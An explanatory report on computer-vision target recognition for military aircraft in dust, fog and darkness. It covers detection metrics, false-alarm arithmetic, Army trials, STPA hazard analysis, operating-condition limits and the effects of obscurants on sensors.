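# Computer vision for detecting and tracking targets in degraded visual environments: failure modes and assurance in military aviation

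## What these systems do and how their performance is measured

Aided target recognition is software that marks likely targets in sensor imagery for a person to judge. The U.S. Army has tested versions of it since the early 1980s, and armed forces now want it on small drones, on remotely operated weapon stations and in the equipment of soldiers on foot. It is most appealing where people see worst, at night or in dust, smoke and clutter, but the software's input is also poorest in those conditions. Anyone deciding whether such a system is fit to use therefore needs to know exactly what it does and how the accuracy its makers quote was measured.

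Soldiers of the 1st Armored Division tried a small drone with aided target recognition software at Fort Irwin, California, during the Army exercise Project Convergence Capstone 5. The drone flew to an area the forward observers could not see, searched it autonomously and sent back the objects its software detected, which appeared on a map display the Army already issues. Lafontaine (2025) explained in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* that without such software, soldiers watch the drone's video themselves, for long periods and over large areas. One squad leader called the system "a game changer". The article comes from the public affairs office of the centre that developed the system, and it gives no count of what the software missed or marked wrongly.

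### Two jobs for the same sensors

Dust or darkness can hide targets, as terrain did at Fort Irwin, even from an observer who is much closer. A degraded visual environment is any set of conditions, such as dust, smoke, fog, snow or darkness, in which a person cannot see well enough to fly or recognise objects unaided. An article by the U.S. Army (2015) also includes rain, cloud and flat light. Aircrews probably fear brownout most, in which a helicopter's rotor wash lifts dust or sand and the crew lose sight of the ground while landing. The Army called degraded visual environments the primary contributing factor in the vast majority of its aviation mishaps over the preceding decade. In support, it said that 80 percent of rotorcraft losses in Iraq and Afghanistan had causes other than enemy action, but poor visibility was only one of those causes.

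Sensors that see through some of this are used for pilotage, which means keeping the aircraft clear of the ground, wires and buildings, and for target marking. For pilotage, the Army experimented with ladar, a scanning laser that records the scene as a three-dimensional cloud of points. The ladar scans the landing zone before the dust rises, and the display then redraws the stored points from the aircraft's current position. The stored points still show where a wall is, but they don't show a person who walked in after the scan, so the method suits pilotage better than target marking. Errors in the two uses also have different consequences. A missed wire can kill the crew, while a false target mark wastes an operator's time or, if the operator believes it, may get someone on the ground killed.

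Aided and automatic recognition differ in whether a person makes the final decision. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) defines aided recognition as software annotating the image and a person deciding whether the annotation is true, whether it matters and what to do about it. In automatic recognition, no person makes these decisions. The standard example is a missile seeker that finds its own target in the last phase of flight.

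A mark can also carry more or less information about the object under it. Army usage, which Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997), in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs*, set out, has four levels:

- **Detection** tells an object from background and sensor noise.
- **Classification** tells a tracked vehicle from a wheeled one.
- **Recognition** tells a tank from an armoured personnel carrier or a self-propelled gun.
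- **Identification** gives the exact type, for example an American M1 tank as against a Soviet-designed T-72.

The differences between the levels matter greatly for the safety of friendly forces, because a system that stops at recognition gives a friendly tank and a hostile one the same label. None of the four levels distinguishes combatants from civilians. Ratches counted identifying intent among the hardest tasks soldiers now face.

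Each level needs more detail than the one before. In the late 1950s John Johnson found that a person could detect an object if the sensor resolved one pair of light and dark lines across the object's narrow side. Recognition required four pairs and identification required eight. The number of line pairs a sensor resolves across a target is inversely proportional to range, so an observer who can just detect a vehicle at 4 kilometres in clear air can recognise it at about 1 kilometre and identify it at 500 metres.

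Machine-learning engineers use the same words more loosely. A neural detector draws a box around an object and assigns it a class in one step, and engineers call the result "detection" whether the class is "vehicle" or "T-72". A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how specific the classes were.

### From pixels to a mark on the display

These systems process images in stages. A sensor turns incoming radiation into a grid of numbers, and image processing reduces the noise and adjusts the contrast. A detector then draws boxes around objects and gives each a class and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame into one continuous record per object. The display shows the marks that remain after these stages, and the operator looks at the image under each mark and accepts it, rejects it or looks again. Later stages cannot recover information lost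 in earlier ones, such as a faint warm patch that image processing has blended into the background.

In the systems of the 1980s, engineers chose by hand what the software should measure on each candidate object, such as the length of its outline or the ratio of its height to its length, whereas a neural detector learns what to measure from examples. A thermal image 640 pixels wide and 512 high is a grid of 327,680 numbers. The first layer of the network slides small grids of weights, often three by three, across the image. At each position it multiplies each pixel beneath the grid by the weight over it and adds the products. A grid with negative weights on its left and positive weights on its right gives a large sum where a cold surface meets a warm one to its right, so it responds to edges. The next layer does the same to those sums and responds to arrangements of edges. Over successive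 layers the maps of sums get coarser, and each cell in them draws on a larger patch of the original image.

If the maps end up sixteen times smaller in each direction, the image becomes a grid of 40 by 32 cells, or 1,280 in all. For each cell, the network outputs four numbers that fix the position and size of a box, and a score between 0 and 1 for every class it has learned. Software discards the boxes that score below a chosen threshold. Where several boxes cover the same object, it keeps the one with the highest score. Some newer designs start from a fixed list of candidate boxes instead of a grid, but their output has the same form. To train the network, people draw boxes by hand on thousands of images, and a training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's boxes come close to theirs.

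The number of cells in each image partly explains why false alarms are so hard to eliminate. With 1,280 cells per image, a network that is wrong in only one cell out of 10,000 still puts a false mark on about one image in eight. Training raises the confidence scores of correct boxes and lowers those of wrong ones, but it does not guarantee that 90 percent of the boxes scored 0.9 are correct, especially in a kind of dust that was absent from the training images.

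### Scoring a detector

A test needs images on which people have already marked the true targets, known as ground truth, and a rule for when a reported box is close enough to a true one. The usual rule for neural detectors is intersection over union, the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

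Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. Many tests accept a detection that scores 0.5 or above, a threshold that is harder to meet for small objects. If a box is three pixels too far right and three too low on a vehicle 100 pixels wide and 50 high, it still scores 0.84. The same error on a distant person, 10 pixels wide and 20 high, gives 0.42. That detection counts as both a missed person and a false alarm, although an operator would have looked in the right place.

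After scoring each report as correct or false, evaluators can calculate three measures. Probability of detection (also called recall) is the share of real targets that the system reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct. False alarm rate is the number of false reports per image, per hour or per area searched. Army evaluators count false alarms per square degree of view for ground sensors, whose view extends to the horizon, and per square kilometre for airborne sensors.

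All three depend on the confidence threshold. The counts below are invented, for a test of 1,000 images that contain 200 real targets.

| Threshold | Correct reports | Missed targets | False reports | Probability of detection | Precision | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 | 140 | 60 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 164 | 36 | 82 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.082 |
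| 0.3 | 180 | 20 | 420 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.420 |

Lowering the threshold finds more targets, but the number of false reports added per extra target keeps rising. Going from 0.9 to 0.7 finds 40 more targets and adds 15 false reports, while going from 0.5 to 0.3 finds 16 more and adds 338. Rates per image can also make false reports seem rarer than they would be in use. A detector that processes one image a second would produce 18 false reports an hour at the setting that gives five per 1,000 images, and about 1,500 an hour at the lowest setting.

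Precision also depends on how common targets are. If the same detector runs at 0.7 over terrain with 20 targets per 1,000 images instead of 200, it still finds 70 percent of them, or 14, and still makes 20 false reports. Its precision drops from 0.88 to 0.41 with no change in the software. A precision figure measured on a test range full of vehicles therefore does not apply to a valley with very few.

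Evaluators often want a curve covering all confidence thresholds instead of one row of the table. In the Army's procedure, as Ratches described it, they sort all the reports from most to least confident and plot probability of detection against false alarm rate as they move down the list. This produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which lies higher and further to the left for a better system. Machine-learning researchers usually plot precision against recall from the same sorted list and call the area under that curve average precision. The four rows above give an average precision of roughly 0.76. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all the classes, and some benchmarks also average it over several overlap thresholds.

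Mean average precision (mAP) is useful for ranking models but is a poor basis for approving them. It averages over all confidence thresholds, whereas a system in service runs at one. It also does not measure the number of false alarms per hour. A detector with an average precision of 0.95 on vehicles and 0.45 on people has a respectable mAP of 0.70, even though detecting people may matter more.

### What the Army's own tests found

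Army laboratories made these measurements long before neural detectors were common. By 1997 they had evaluated more than 75 recognition systems, many of them on images of a 400-to-1 scale model of terrain with hand-painted targets, rocks and trees that mimicked a thermal scene. The systems of the early 1980s detected no more than 70 percent of targets in low clutter and identified the type of vehicle little better than chance. Later systems, which compared each candidate object with stored templates, detected about 80 percent of targets in low to medium clutter.

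Detection rate alone can make a system look ready for use when it is not. In one experiment in the 1997 review, people and machines examined the same images, with fairly benign clutter. On average the machines detected 69 percent of the targets and the people 68 percent, but the machines produced 8.2 false alarms per square degree and the people 0.23. In a view 4 degrees wide and 3 high, that is about 98 false alarms for the machines and three for the people. The machines did as well as people at sorting vehicles into three types, but with eight types they were right 29 percent of the time and people 59 percent.

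Ratches and colleagues could not predict such results from the images because they had no way to measure clutter, which depends on what the observer is looking for. They noted that in thermal imagery of the American desert, cacti look like people but almost nothing looks like a car, so people are harder to find than cars in the same scene.

By 2011 the case for the technology rested on speed. Ratches reported that a person using the software could find targets in about a tenth of the time a person alone needed. Medium and high clutter still caused an unacceptable number of false alarms, and in ground-to-ground use there could be enough for the operator to switch the system off. Airborne systems did somewhat better, partly because fewer things on the ground resemble a vehicle when seen from above, and partly because the aircraft's known altitude helps to estimate range and therefore a target's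 expected size. Ratches also acknowledged that the evidence on military reliability was largely classified. Both reviews describe older algorithms, so their figures don't show how accurate a current detector is, but any system with a threshold still has to trade misses against false alarms.

### Where use stands in 2026

Mathew Wilson, who leads the work on small drones, said in August 2025 that the Army had not yet fielded aided recognition, and much of the American activity since then has been trials. In November 2025 the 4th Infantry Division used it in an exercise to find tanks for the artillery. According to Edwards (2025), in *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*, soldiers had spent a week training the models on old vehicle hulks in the impact area, and the software then identified a hulk as a tank, which generated a fire mission. This was a very easy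 test, because the models had just trained on the same hulks. The software did well on single targets, and the division left multiple simultaneous targets for later tests.

In 2026 the Army's C5ISR Center, which runs the drone work, adapted its software with an operational unit and planned a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov reported that the Army trains the models on imagery from a range of environments to find hidden or camouflaged targets in degraded conditions, but gave no detection or false alarm rates for those conditions. Army aviation wants drones with several kinds of sensor to fly ahead of its crewed helicopters. In Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*, Maj. Gen. Cain Baker, the centre's commander, warned against giving pilots more tablets to view the drones' output.

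The F-35 fighter trial of February 2026 did not use computer vision, though it is often mentioned alongside systems that do. Lockheed Martin (2026) flew a model that identified ambiguous emitters (sources of radar or radio signals) and showed the result on the pilot's display. Engineers then labelled new emitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. The company presents this speed as a benefit, but an approving authority would treat a retrained model as a new model, and the company's account includes no testing between the retraining and the flight. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) raised a separate doubt about training data, which are scarce because unfriendly states hide what their aircraft can do.

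*CUAS Close-In Kinetic Defeat Enhancement* was a call to companies from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, and it closed in May 2026. The Unit sought aided recognition for an existing remotely operated gun mount, mainly against small drones and secondarily against vehicles and people. The system should detect a drone at about 600 metres and allow engagement at no less than about 100 metres. A drone flying straight in at 30 metres per second covers the distance between those points in about 17 seconds, which is all the time an operator has to judge whether the software has marked a real target. The call requires a human in the loop and a return to normal operation if the recognition software fails. Its only accuracy requirement is that the system minimise false positives, and it gives no figure for them or for probability of detection. Military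 Times described another part of the call as adding aided recognition to small arms. The Unit's own description of that part is of rounds that steer towards targets the soldier has selected manually, so the role of recognition software there is unclear.

Soldiers on foot may eventually see such marks through a head-worn display, which two companies are competing to supply to the Army. Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2* reports that Anduril has built hundreds of headsets and plans to supply hundreds of an upgraded version for testing from early 2027, and that the Army may choose between the suppliers in 2028. Rivet has delivered 70 pairs of smart glasses, according to Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026).

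Ukraine has moved further into regular use of these systems. Its defence ministry lists 46 AI products on the state marketplace for military technology, including target-recognition modules, and eventually wants every frontline drone to have machine vision. The ministry says a person makes the final choice of target, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Україна розширює застосування ШІ на фронті*. Once locked on, however, a drone can continue to the target by itself even if jamming cuts the radio link. Recognition in such a flight is aided until lock-on, but once the link is lost, the operator cannot reverse a mistaken choice.

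## Setting the operating conditions and the error rates that can be tolerated

Before anyone can test such a system, its maker and its buyer have to agree where it should work and how often it may be wrong. The claim that a detector "works in dust" specifies neither. Dust can be a thin haze over a road or the dense cloud under a landing helicopter, and a truck with a hot engine may show through dust that hides a parked one. A trial cannot test the claim because no result could prove it wrong. If the detector misses the truck, the maker can reply that the dust was too thick, and if it finds the truck, the buyer still doesn't know whether the dust was thick enough to matter.

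### Conditions as measurable ranges

The operating conditions, or operational design domain, are the weather, light, terrain, viewing distances, targets and sensor settings in which the maker claims the system works. Each condition needs limits and a way to measure it. The limits below are hypothetical, for a thermal camera that marks vehicles and people for a helicopter crew at night.

| Condition | How to measure it | Claimed range |
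|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Instrument that records how much light the air removes | 1 to 10 km |
| Obscurant | Type, and mass per square metre along the line of sight | Dry mineral dust up to 10 g/m²; no smoke, fog or snow |
| Light | Light meter on the ground | Below 1 lux |
| Temperature difference | Calibrated thermal camera close to the target | Target 2 to 15 °C warmer than its background |
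| Range | Satellite positions of aircraft and target | Vehicles 200 to 1,500 m; people 200 to 500 m |
| Target classes | Written list with example images | Wheeled vehicles, tracked vehicles, standing people |
| Aircraft motion | The aircraft's own motion sensors | Up to 40 knots, turning at up to 2 degrees a second |

Such a list shows users what they can't assume. This detector's maker claims nothing about people lying down, so an operator can't treat a field where the detector marks no one as free of casualties or of civilians taking cover. The list limits the rate of turn because turning blurs the image. If a camera spreads 640 pixels across 10 degrees and exposes each frame for 10 milliseconds, a turn of 5 degrees a second smears the scene over about three pixels, and a person 500 metres away is about four pixels wide. At 2 degrees a second, the smear is little more than one pixel.

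Separate limits are not enough, because the conditions act together. Suppose a truck is 4 °C warmer than the road and the dust lets through 10 percent of the thermal radiation. The camera then receives a difference of about 0.4 °C. If the truck is 2 °C warmer, the difference falls to about 0.2 °C, which may be too faint to find. Read literally, the table means the system will find the coolest truck at the longest range in the thickest dust, a combination the maker may never have tried. In *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA, the European Union's civil aviation regulator, asks applicants to link ranges where one depends on another. Here, the maker could claim that the system works in dust above 5 g/m² only for targets within 500 metres and at least 4 °C warmer than their background.

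EASA also separates the conditions for the whole system from those for the trained model inside it. The model's only input is pixels, so its conditions include brightness, contrast and blur. If the camera spreads 10 °C over 256 grey levels, the truck that differs from the road by 0.4 °C will differ from it by about 10 levels in the image. Translating physical conditions into image properties matters in flight because a helicopter will rarely carry an instrument to measure the dust ahead, but software can measure contrast in every frame. Engineers have to work out most of this translation themselves. EASA offers only limited guidance, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center.

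A maker can avoid a lot of difficulty by choosing easy operating conditions. One of EASA's worked examples is Daedalean's landing aid, which uses a camera on the aircraft's nose to find runways. Its operating conditions cover altitude, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, brightness and contrast, and they limit it to daytime, hard runways and weather good enough for visual flight. The maker of a system for brownout can't exclude poor visibility, because that is when buyers need the system.

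Dividing each of the seven conditions in the table into just three bands gives 2,187 combinations, which is too many to test exhaustively. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice to everyone the authority regulates, treats testing in all foreseeable conditions as infeasible. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and the number of trials each one needs depends on the error rate the system must meet.

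### Tracing harm back to a single cue

How often an error can be tolerated depends on its possible consequences. Traditional safety analysis examines which parts could fail, how often and with what result. This suits a pump or a generator, but a detector can miss one wire in ten without any part having failed, so a repair would not prevent further misses.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. The safety office of the U.S. Army's Aviation and Missile Command has identified it as a technique for evaluating systems that contain AI. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* presents the office's version in four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions and identify loss scenarios. A single cue, such as a line on a helicopter crew's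 display that marks a wire across the approach path, is enough to show how the steps work.

The analysis begins with the people who could lose something. Mutuel's list, for a reconnaissance helicopter that the Army has since cancelled, runs from commanders and aircrew to maintainers, ground troops and noncombatants, so a villager's death counts as a loss just as a pilot's does. The analysts then derive hazards from the losses. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. For the wire cue, the loss is the death of the crew and the hazard is a helicopter too close to a wire. Camera failure is only one possible cause of that hazard, and analysts who started from it could easily overlook accidents in which the camera works.

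Next the analysts draw the control structure. The crew move the flight controls, which move the helicopter, and information returns to the crew through the windscreen, the instruments and the cue. The cue depends on the camera, the detector, the tracker and the display. Drawing these links can be useful in itself. When analysts applied the method to the Army's planned new helicopters and the drones that fly with them, they found missing interfaces.

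The analysts then examine how each control action could be unsafe. It can be absent when someone needs it, present when it does harm, badly timed, or wrong in duration. Strictly speaking, a cue is information for the crew and not a command, but Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues (2016), in *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*, analysed the cockpit cautions of a Black Hawk helicopter in this way. Leveson and Thomas consider the distinction minor, because analysts would find missing or late information anyway when they looked for causes. For the wire cue the result might be:

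| How the cue can be unsafe | Example during an approach in dust | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No line appears although a wire crosses the path | Mark wires that cross the path |
| Given | A line appears where there is no wire, and the crew turn towards a real obstacle | Do not mark wires that are not there |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The line appears when the crew can no longer climb clear | Mark the wire at least 8 seconds before the helicopter reaches it |
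| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The line vanishes while the helicopter is still approaching the wire | Keep the line until the helicopter has passed the wire |

The timing requirement also sets a minimum detection range. If the crew need 3 seconds to react and the helicopter needs 5 to climb clear, a helicopter approaching at 40 knots, about 21 metres a second, travels 165 metres in that time. If the software takes another second to confirm the wire, it has to detect the wire at 185 metres or more. A detector that found 99 percent of wires, but only at 100 metres, would find them too late for the helicopter to climb clear.

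Analysts using STPA search for loss scenarios, the reasons an unsafe cue might occur, and this search reveals hazards in which no part has failed. For example, dust blows across a wire, the detector's confidence falls below its threshold and the display removes the line marking it. The crew see a clear path and continue. The camera, detector and display have all met their specifications, and the crew have followed their training. The flaw is the designers' rule that a wire needs no mark once the camera loses sight of it.

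Leveson and Thomas describe an incident involving U.S. Navy aircraft. During a planned test, a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Designers had programmed the software to substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy missile and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

Abrecht and colleagues identified 126 unsafe control actions in their analysis of the Black Hawk's electrical and flight control systems. They also found that the priority ranking of cautions could hide one the crew needed, even when no component had failed. An earlier, conventional assessment had considered the loss of altitude, heading and airspeed indications separately, and rated each loss as marginal in a degraded visual environment. A crew that loses two of them at once in dust is in far more danger. The same assessment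 rated loss of communication as marginal, although investigators had cited it as an important cause of the 1994 friendly-fire loss of a Black Hawk, which killed everyone on board.

Much of the evidence for STPA comes from people with a stake in it. Leveson, who devised the method, co-wrote the Black Hawk study. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports that experts from five aviation and space bodies used STPA to find real flaws that independent teams had missed with existing methods. That is stronger evidence than a favourable opinion, but most of the other findings are the participants' own judgements, and Thomas also co-wrote the handbook. Mutuel is more cautious and calls such analyses an avenue but "not a complete solution".

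STPA also deliberately leaves out probabilities, so it can show that a missing wire cue matters but not how many missing cues an authority should accept.

### How many errors each harm allows

The tolerable rate of missed wires depends on the accident rate that an authority will accept. Suppose the authority accepts one wire strike per 100,000 flight hours, and a crew meet a wire in their path once every 100 hours. That allows one strike per 1,000 wires. If the crew overlook one wire in ten in clear air, the system may miss one in 100. In dust so thick that the crew see no wires, the system may miss only one in 1,000, a tenth of the clear-air rate, even though detection is hardest in these conditions.

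The clear-air figure also depends on the crew and the system missing different wires. If both miss thin wires against dark trees, the combined miss rate will be higher than the product of their separate miss rates.

The share of threats missed depends heavily on whether the crew keep looking. If the crew alone would find 60 percent of threats and the system alone would find 90 percent, together they miss 4 percent, assuming their errors are independent. If the crew leave the search to the system, they miss 10 percent.

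The rate at which software marks friendly or civilian vehicles as hostile needs to be measured separately, because a detection rate counts any correctly boxed vehicle as a success. Suppose an area contains two hostile vehicles and 40 that are friendly or civilian. The software marks 90 percent of the hostile vehicles as hostile, but also marks 5 percent of the others as hostile. On average, 1.8 hostile marks are right and 2 are wrong, so more than half are on the wrong vehicles despite the 5 percent error rate. It may be better for the display to show only "vehicle", which would prevent the software from mislabeling a friend as hostile, though the crew would then have to establish who is in the vehicle by other means.

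When a track jumps to another object, the operator's judgement about the first object is wrongly applied to the second. For example, an operator may have confirmed that a truck is a threat, and a moment later the mark is on the car beside it. If there is a 2 percent chance of a jump each time a vehicle passes behind a tree, the chance of at least one jump after 20 trees is 33 percent. A requirement should therefore limit jumps per confirmed track, because a rate per frame would make them look negligible.

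### Why most alerts can be false

Precision drops as targets become rarer, and on a real flight they may be very rare. At 30 frames a second, a video detector processes 108,000 frames an hour, so one false alarm per 10,000 frames amounts to 10.8 an hour. Suppose that one real target appears each hour and the system detects 90 percent of them, which gives 0.9 real alerts an hour. The share of alerts that are real is then

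$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 10.8} \approx 0.077$$

or about 8 percent. Twelve of every 13 alerts are false. Better detection would hardly help: a system that found every target would raise the real share only to 8.5 percent.

For half of the alerts to be real, false alarms must be no more common than real alerts, which means 0.9 an hour, or one per 120,000 frames. That is 12 times fewer than before. For nine alerts in ten to be real, the limit is 0.1 an hour, or about one per million frames. In general, if $n$ real targets appear each hour, the system detects a proportion $p$ of them and the crew want a proportion $s$ of alerts to be real, the tolerable number of false alarms per hour is

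$$F = np\,\frac{1-s}{s}$$

The rarer the targets, the stricter the limit becomes, as the table shows for the same 90 percent detection.

| Real targets per hour | Share of alerts that are real, at 10.8 false alarms an hour | False alarms per hour that make half of alerts real | Frames per false alarm at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 9 | 12,000 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.9 | 120,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.09 | 1,200,000 |

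Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, described the same problem in cars. Collisions are so rare that most of the alerts from even a sensitive alarm with a low false alarm rate are false. People come to dislike and ignore such alarms, so the share of alerts that are real matters as much as the number of alerts.

The calculation treats every false frame as a new alert, but a rock that resembles a truck in one frame usually resembles one in the next. If false frames come in runs of 12 and the display shows each run as one alert, the same 10.8 false frames an hour produce only 0.9 false alerts an hour, and half of all alerts are real. The false alarm rate per frame is therefore a poor guide to how many false alerts a crew will see. A better specification is false alerts per flight hour, counted at the display, over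 terrain where real targets are as rare as they will be in use.

### At least as good as what it replaces

An authority can also set its target relative to current practice. Where AI replaces or supplements existing software or human decisions, the Military Aviation Authority suggests that performance "Globally At Least Equivalent" to the existing target may be appropriate, if that target is still acceptable. It wants the targets defined for the operating context and shown to be met with a level of confidence that matches the risk. In its guidance for civil aircraft, EASA similarly says that AI should bring no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. In a later paper for a meeting of civil aviation authorities, EASA added that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

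The British notice does not define "globally". If it means performance averaged over all flights, a system could pass while performing worse than crews in dust, where they need it most. Suppose crews find 90 percent of wires in clear air and 60 percent in dust, while the system finds 95 percent and 50 percent. If four in five wires are in clear air, the system finds 86 percent overall and the crews find 84 percent. Comparing performance separately within each range of conditions would reveal the system's shortfall in dust.

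Such a comparison needs a figure for how well people detect obstacles in dust. The Army's 1997 comparison of people and machines used fairly easy images, so its figure for people does not apply. Evaluators would have to put crews through many approaches in measured dust without telling them where the wires were. If crews found only 12 of 20 wires, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 81 percent, so a system that found 65 percent would be neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Without an adequate measurement, "at least equivalent" has no numerical baseline, and a manufacturer can choose whichever one makes its system look best.

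It is also often unclear what the system replaces. Nearly any detector will look good compared with the naked eye in full brownout, but a crew watching plain thermal video would be a tougher comparison. Sometimes the current practice is to turn back, which avoids the risk of a wire strike at the landing site. Suppose a unit makes 10 landings in dust a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wire strike. A new system cuts the chance to 1 in 2,500, and commanders respond by ordering 50 such landings a year. Each landing is safer, but the expected number of strikes doubles, from 0.01 to 0.02 a year. An authority that uses the equivalence test should therefore also set a limit on total risk, and review that limit if the system leads crews to fly in conditions they used to avoid.

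## Choosing sensors for dust, smoke, fog and darkness

A truck fades from view in dust because the grains in front of it block some of its light and scatter other light towards the observer. How much they block depends on the wavelength, so a sensor using another wavelength may still find the truck. A buyer cannot tell from visibility alone whether it will. The limit of 10 grams of dust per square metre in the hypothetical operating conditions above is not enough either, because the same mass of dust blocks far more radiation when the grains are small.

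### Why particle size matters

Particles absorb radiation, which turns it into heat, or scatter it, which sends it off in another direction. Both weaken the beam from the target. Scattering also sends sunlight or the glare of a searchlight into the camera from the side, and this lays a pale veil over the scene. Engineers call the total loss from the beam extinction. In an even cloud, each metre removes the same fraction of what is left, so the share $T$ that survives a distance $R$ is

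$$T = e^{-\sigma R}$$

where $\sigma$, the extinction coefficient, measures how strongly the cloud blocks that wavelength. Visibility, by convention, is the distance at which a black object against the horizon keeps only 2 percent of its contrast. Since $e^{-3.9}$ is about 0.02, the visibility is

$$V = \frac{3.9}{\sigma}$$

When visibility is 500 metres, the extinction coefficient $\sigma$ is 7.8 per kilometre and about 10 percent of a target's contrast remains at 300 metres. In a thermal band with a third of that extinction, about 46 percent would remain. The ratio of one third is illustrative, and it does not hold in fog with large droplets, where a thermal camera can do worse than the eye.

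The ratio depends mainly on how large the particles are compared with the wavelength. The wavelength is about 0.5 micrometres for green light, 10 micrometres for long-wave thermal radiation and 3.2 millimetres for a 94-gigahertz radar. A particle much smaller than the wavelength scatters very little, and doubling the wavelength cuts its scattering to a sixteenth. Scattering is strong once the particle is about as wide as the wavelength, and a particle many times wider blocks roughly the same amount at every wavelength. Most particles in wood smoke are less than a micrometre across, so thermal radiation gets through fairly well. Fog droplets can be 10 micrometres or more across, so thermal radiation loses much of this advantage in fog.

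Brownout dust can be far coarser. *Sandblaster 2 Support of See-Through Technologies for Particulate Brownout* (Cowherd, 2007) describes tests for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, after a literature search had found hardly any measurements of such clouds. Six types of helicopter and tiltrotor flew slowly past air samplers at Yuma, over desert soil tilled to raise as much dust as possible. Rotor wash can lift grains of 200 micrometres and more, though they soon fall out in ordinary wind. Such grains are 20 times the long-wave thermal wavelength, so a thermal camera has little advantage over the eye against them, but they are only a sixteenth of the radar's wavelength.

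Grain size also determines how much radiation a given mass of dust blocks. For grains much larger than the wavelength, with density $\rho$ and diameter $d$, and a mass $M$ per square metre along the line of sight, the surviving share is roughly

$$T = e^{-3M/(\rho d)}$$

Mineral dust at 10 grams per square metre lets 56 percent of the radiation through if the grains are 20 micrometres across, and 89 percent if they are 100 micrometres across. A manufacturer that states a dust limit in grams per square metre should therefore also state the grain size.

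### Fog can change within the hour

The best evidence here on thermal cameras in fog is old but extensive. Shields (1981), in *An Analysis of Infrared and Visible Atmospheric Extinction Measurements in Europe*, analysed about 7,000 hours of data from a Dutch air base, covering two summers and a winter. For mist and fog, Shields divided the extinction caused by particles in each thermal band by the extinction of visible light. The table gives the summer ratios and applies them to an example target 300 metres away in 500-metre visibility.

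| Summer mist and fog | Mid-wave ratio | Contrast left, mid-wave | Long-wave ratio | Contrast left, long-wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.06 | 87% | 0.05 | 88% |
| Exceeded in 1 measurement in 5 | 0.16 | 69% | 0.10 | 79% |
| Exceeded in 1 measurement in 20 | 0.87 | 13% | 0.42 | 37% |

Thermal cameras would usually have performed very well, much better than the illustrative third implies. In the worst cases, though, the mid-wave band was barely better than visible light. Standard models of advection fog, which forms when moist air drifts over a colder surface, give ratios of 1.08 to 1.24. At 1.24, less than 6 percent of the contrast would be left.

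Visibility was a poor predictor of these cases. High and low ratios both occurred in thin mist and in dense fog, and Shields found no consistent link with wind either. During one long episode, the ratio ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 while visibility stayed poor. In the same example, a rise from 0.2 to 1.2 would reduce the surviving contrast from 63 percent to 6 percent. A successful trial flight is therefore weak evidence of how the sensor will perform in the same fog two hours later. The frequencies apply only to that site, but the ratio's instability is a good reason to measure thermal transmission directly during a trial instead of inferring it from a visibility meter.

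Fog also blurs the image. *Measuring resolution degradation of long-wavelength infrared imagery in fog* (Redman, van der Laan and colleagues, 2019) reports that scattering reduces resolution, among other effects, although engineers usually attribute poor imaging in fog to reduced visibility alone. The transmission law doesn't account for this blurring, so predictions based on it can overstate how well a camera will show small objects.

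### Too little heat difference, or too few pixels

A thermal camera can distinguish a target from its background only if their apparent temperatures differ. Apparent temperature depends on a surface's actual temperature, how readily it emits heat and what it reflects, so bare metal reflecting a cold sky can look colder than painted metal at the same temperature. Thin steel warms and cools faster than soil, so a parked truck is often warmer than the ground by afternoon and colder by night, and at some point in between, the two match. This thermal crossover typically happens twice a day, some time after sunrise and again around sunset. The truck can then vanish from the image even in clear air, apart from any hot parts such as a running engine.

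Dust or fog makes thermal crossover last longer. Suppose the temperature difference between a truck and the ground changes by 4 °C an hour, and the camera needs a difference of 0.5 °C to show the truck. In clear air, the truck is hidden for 15 minutes as it goes from 0.5 °C warmer than the ground to 0.5 °C cooler. If dust lets through only 10 percent of the thermal contrast, the real difference has to reach 5 °C before the camera shows the truck, which stays hidden for two and a half hours. A trial held only at midnight could miss this problem.

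The target must also cover enough pixels. If each pixel spans 0.1 milliradian, it covers 20 centimetres at 2 kilometres, so a vehicle 2.3 metres wide is about 11 pixels across. Each pair of light and dark lines takes at least two pixels, so Johnson's criteria require about eight pixels for recognition and 16 for identification. Eleven pixels are therefore enough to recognise the vehicle but not to identify it. A person half a metre wide is only two or three pixels across.

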